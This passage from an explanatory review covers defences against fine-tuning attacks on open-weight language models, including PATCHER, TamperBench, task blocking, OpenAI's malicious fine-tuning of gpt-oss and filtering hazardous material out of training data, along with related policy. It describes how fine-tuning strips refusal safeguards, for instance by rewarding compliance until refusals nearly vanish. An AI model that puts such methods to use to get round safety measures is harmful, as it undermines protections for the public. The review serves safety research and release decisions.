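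The improvement shrank when the adversary used examples from a different collection. The success rate was then 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary safety training, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. PATCHER did somewhat better on two other sets of requests after the same attack, but on one of them the success rate was still 57.3%. Its protection also weakened as the adversary's dataset grew. A real adversary chooses the data, so these results are a better guide to PATCHER's value as a defence than the 18.2%.

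Training against simulated 50-step attacks gave little protection. Training against 300-step attacks gave much more, but the gains shrank beyond that. The paper's explanation is that the simulated and real attacks use different data and so diverge. If that is right, the variety of simulated attacks may now matter more than their length. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks could make protection more general, and that running such training for longer, or during pre-training, might also help.

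PATCHER took 2.25 times as long to train as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long in a version that runs the attack and the defence in parallel but needs more memory. The extra time is practical for a small model. The developers also tested PATCHER on models with four and eight billion weights, but these are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

### TamperBench

The developers of these defences each chose their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied a common set of tests to 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. It used nine types of attack, including harmless fine-tuning that might accidentally weaken safeguards. For each pairing of a model and an attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result.

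They accepted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that agrees to every request but can no longer do much. In one case, unrestricted fine-tuning cut a model's score from 59% to 18%. The limit is sensible and gives fair credit to a defence like SEAM, since a model that collapses under attack does not count as a success for the adversary.

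The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 or more, so larger models do not seem to be safer.

TAR, one of the five defended models, reduced the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model without a defence. But it scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Some of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

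Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which the researchers report this comparison. SDD, one of these four, is meant to make a model's answers deteriorate during harmful fine-tuning, much like SEAM. Its failure is some reason to doubt SEAM, though the two use different training methods. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

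Some of these defences were designed for weaker adversaries, so the researchers also tried a much shorter attack with only a little harmful data. They used this attack to tune the settings of Booster, which simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning, and a version of TAR. Tuning Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning the TAR version reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

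A defence that works only against weak attacks could still be useful. For example, a company may accidentally include a few harmful examples when it fine-tunes a model on its own records. But someone who is trying to defeat the safeguards will move on to stronger attacks.

TamperBench covered only defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, so it did not test data filtering, which keeps hazardous material out of the training data. It also did not test SEAM or PATCHER, and the evidence for both comes from their own developers.

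## What the idea contributes to decisions about releasing weights

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed task blocking partly for political reasons. In *Self-Destructing Models*, they warned that if people regularly adapted open models for harm, regulators would turn to existing tools, such as restrictions on access. One proposal for the European Union's AI Act would have placed liability on open-source models, giving developers a reason to keep their weights private. Task blocking would give regulators another option by building protection into the weights. Henderson and colleagues hoped it would ease the tension between openness and safety, and in some cases remove it.

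No method has yet given a large language model that kind of protection, so developers and governments have had to make decisions about open weights without it.

### The cases for openness and for restriction

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) for the president after receiving 332 public comments. The report covers both sides of the argument. It says open weights help researchers with small budgets and users with confidential data, and reduce a few large companies' control of the AI market. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024), the policy director of the Open Technology Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the report and its finding that open models can also benefit public safety. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi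 models, gives the example that open models let more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

The case for restriction starts from developers' loss of control once they release the weights. They cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them, and anyone who removes the safeguards can pass the altered model on. Waiting for proof of harm is also risky because, as NTIA accepts, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone has built or released a dangerous model.

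Task blocking would address only some of the reasons for restricting the release of weights. It could make a downloaded model less useful to an adversary, but the developer still could not monitor or recall it.

### What official bodies have asked for

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather evidence, including on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to act on it. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

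The report came out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order covered large models that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to become so, even if they had safeguards. Refusal training would therefore not have affected whether the order covered a model. Effective task blocking might have, if the model lacked the dangerous ability to begin with, because it could no longer easily be modified to gain it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

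Governments now carry out some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test by British and American government institutes in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking but ahead of other open-weight models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

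*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of voluntary guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in July 2024. NIST asks developers to identify how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and reduce it before deployment. The draft focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for checking whether they would work in practice. It took comments on the draft until March 2025. Werner later added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) saying that the draft was still a current initiative in August 2025.

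The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring what task blocking was meant to provide. Companies that sign it agree to make the safeguards on their most capable models robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the company releases the model. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for such models from August 2026. Since determined attackers have so far been able to fine-tune away the safeguards on open-weight models, a developer may find it easier to show that its model would not be very dangerous without them.

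China has moved towards restricting particular technologies, but not open weights in general. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that China proposed draft export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. This partly fits the 2023 prediction, since the government responded to a fear of misuse with a policy tool it already had.

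### Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

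Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, some of which involved finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

The biology training substantially raised the model's scores on many tests. OpenAI compared the result with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, it roughly equalled o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight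 rival. The hacking exercises hardly helped, and without hints the model failed every task that involved breaking into a simulated network.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so they may have underestimated what an adversary could already do with those models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. Their reassuring finding about hacking applies to the models of 2025 and is only weak evidence about today's.

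Malicious fine-tuning and task blocking assume the same kind of adversary, but malicious fine-tuning only measures the danger. It requires a training run and leaves the released model's utility unchanged, but if the result is alarming, the developer still has to find a protection or keep the weights private. For a release decision, OpenAI's comparison with other available models is more useful than the 2023 paper's comparison with random weights, because few adversaries would train a model from scratch when they could download a better one.

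Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new release with existing models has a weakness, because each release might add only a little risk while a series of them could eventually make very dangerous capabilities available to everyone. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too. They expect that future releases will probably need new approaches, and cite the self-destructing models paper and TAR among their examples. In 2025, then, OpenAI did not use task blocking but saw that it might need it later.

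### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. Their strongest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

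They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, covering about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). That was more than ten times as much as the other defences the team tested, which tried to suppress the knowledge after the model had learned it. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those defences but did not make the filtered models more knowledgeable about biological threats.

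Still, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get, noting that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. That cost is a real obstacle for an individual but probably not for a government.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, and did well on questions about biological threats when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this ability, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An adversary who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so this failure matters most where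 the information is harder to understand or apply than to find.

Filtering only removes the head start a model gets from pre-training on a subject, whereas task blocking tries to make the model hard to teach. The adversary still benefits from everything else the model learned, including how to read a scientific paper, so a filtered model would not meet the 2023 definition of a self-destructing model. Filtering doesn't require the developer to predict how an adversary will fine-tune the model, but the developer must recognise the hazardous documents and act before pre-training. A partial reduction may achieve little, since OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

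Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is harder to address this way than biology because it relies heavily on general programming skill.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering hacking-related material out of a model's training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

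The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of 81% for the released model, 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3.

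Those figures describe the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone had fine-tuned it. An adversary with suitable security tasks could train it further, and the 90.5% version suggests how much hacking ability it could regain. The cuts left K3.1 Pro a strong coding model, but that is also why so much of its hacking ability remains. In principle, task blocking could do better by making exploits hard to learn even for a model that programs well. But MLAC's only demonstration separated two labels on short biographies, and programming and hacking have far more in common than those labels do.

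### Objections to task blocking

An adversary who finds that one model is blocked can download another. The 2023 paper raises this problem for access restrictions, which work only if every developer of a comparable model agrees to them, and it applies equally to task blocking. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, which is higher than the released Kimi model scored. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek's model. Because the public already had DeepSeek's model, the cuts withheld 4.8 points of hacking ability, rather than the full 9.5 points by which they lowered Kimi's score.

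That is still a benefit, and it fits Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A block is most valuable on the model that would otherwise be the most dangerous available, and it stays valuable until someone releases an equally dangerous model without a block. But Moonshot also defends its release by saying K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison is less convincing, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off.

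Others object that task blocking lets a developer decide alone what counts as harmful. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tasks involves value judgements and may reflect the developer's biases, and they call for a range of perspectives. They add that standard licences for foundation models already list forbidden uses. But a developer can exempt a hospital or a university from a licence's terms, and can't do the same with blocked weights because everyone downloads the same ones. The method also works on any task for which the developer has data, so a company could use it to stop people building competitors to its paid products. Developers could at least publish what they have blocked and why, which would fit the NIST draft's broader request that they disclose how they manage misuse. Outsiders could then challenge the choice, though changing it would require a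 new release.

A weak safeguard may also be worse than none if it leads a developer to release a model they would otherwise have kept private. "Self-Destructing Models" warns of this overconfidence and predicts that adversaries will learn to overcome some techniques. The warning was justified, because TAR's developers initially claimed far more resistance than it had. The 2023 paper recommends using task blocking only as one layer among several. That helps when the other layers work independently, but most of them no longer apply once someone has downloaded the weights.

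A better way to decide whether to release weights is to fine-tune the model maliciously and measure what it can do after a serious attack. A safeguard then gets credit only for the harm it still prevents at that point. But O'Brien and colleagues caution that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, because a different attack might work better. The developer therefore needs a margin of safety, and a larger one for weights that people will still be attacking years later with better methods.
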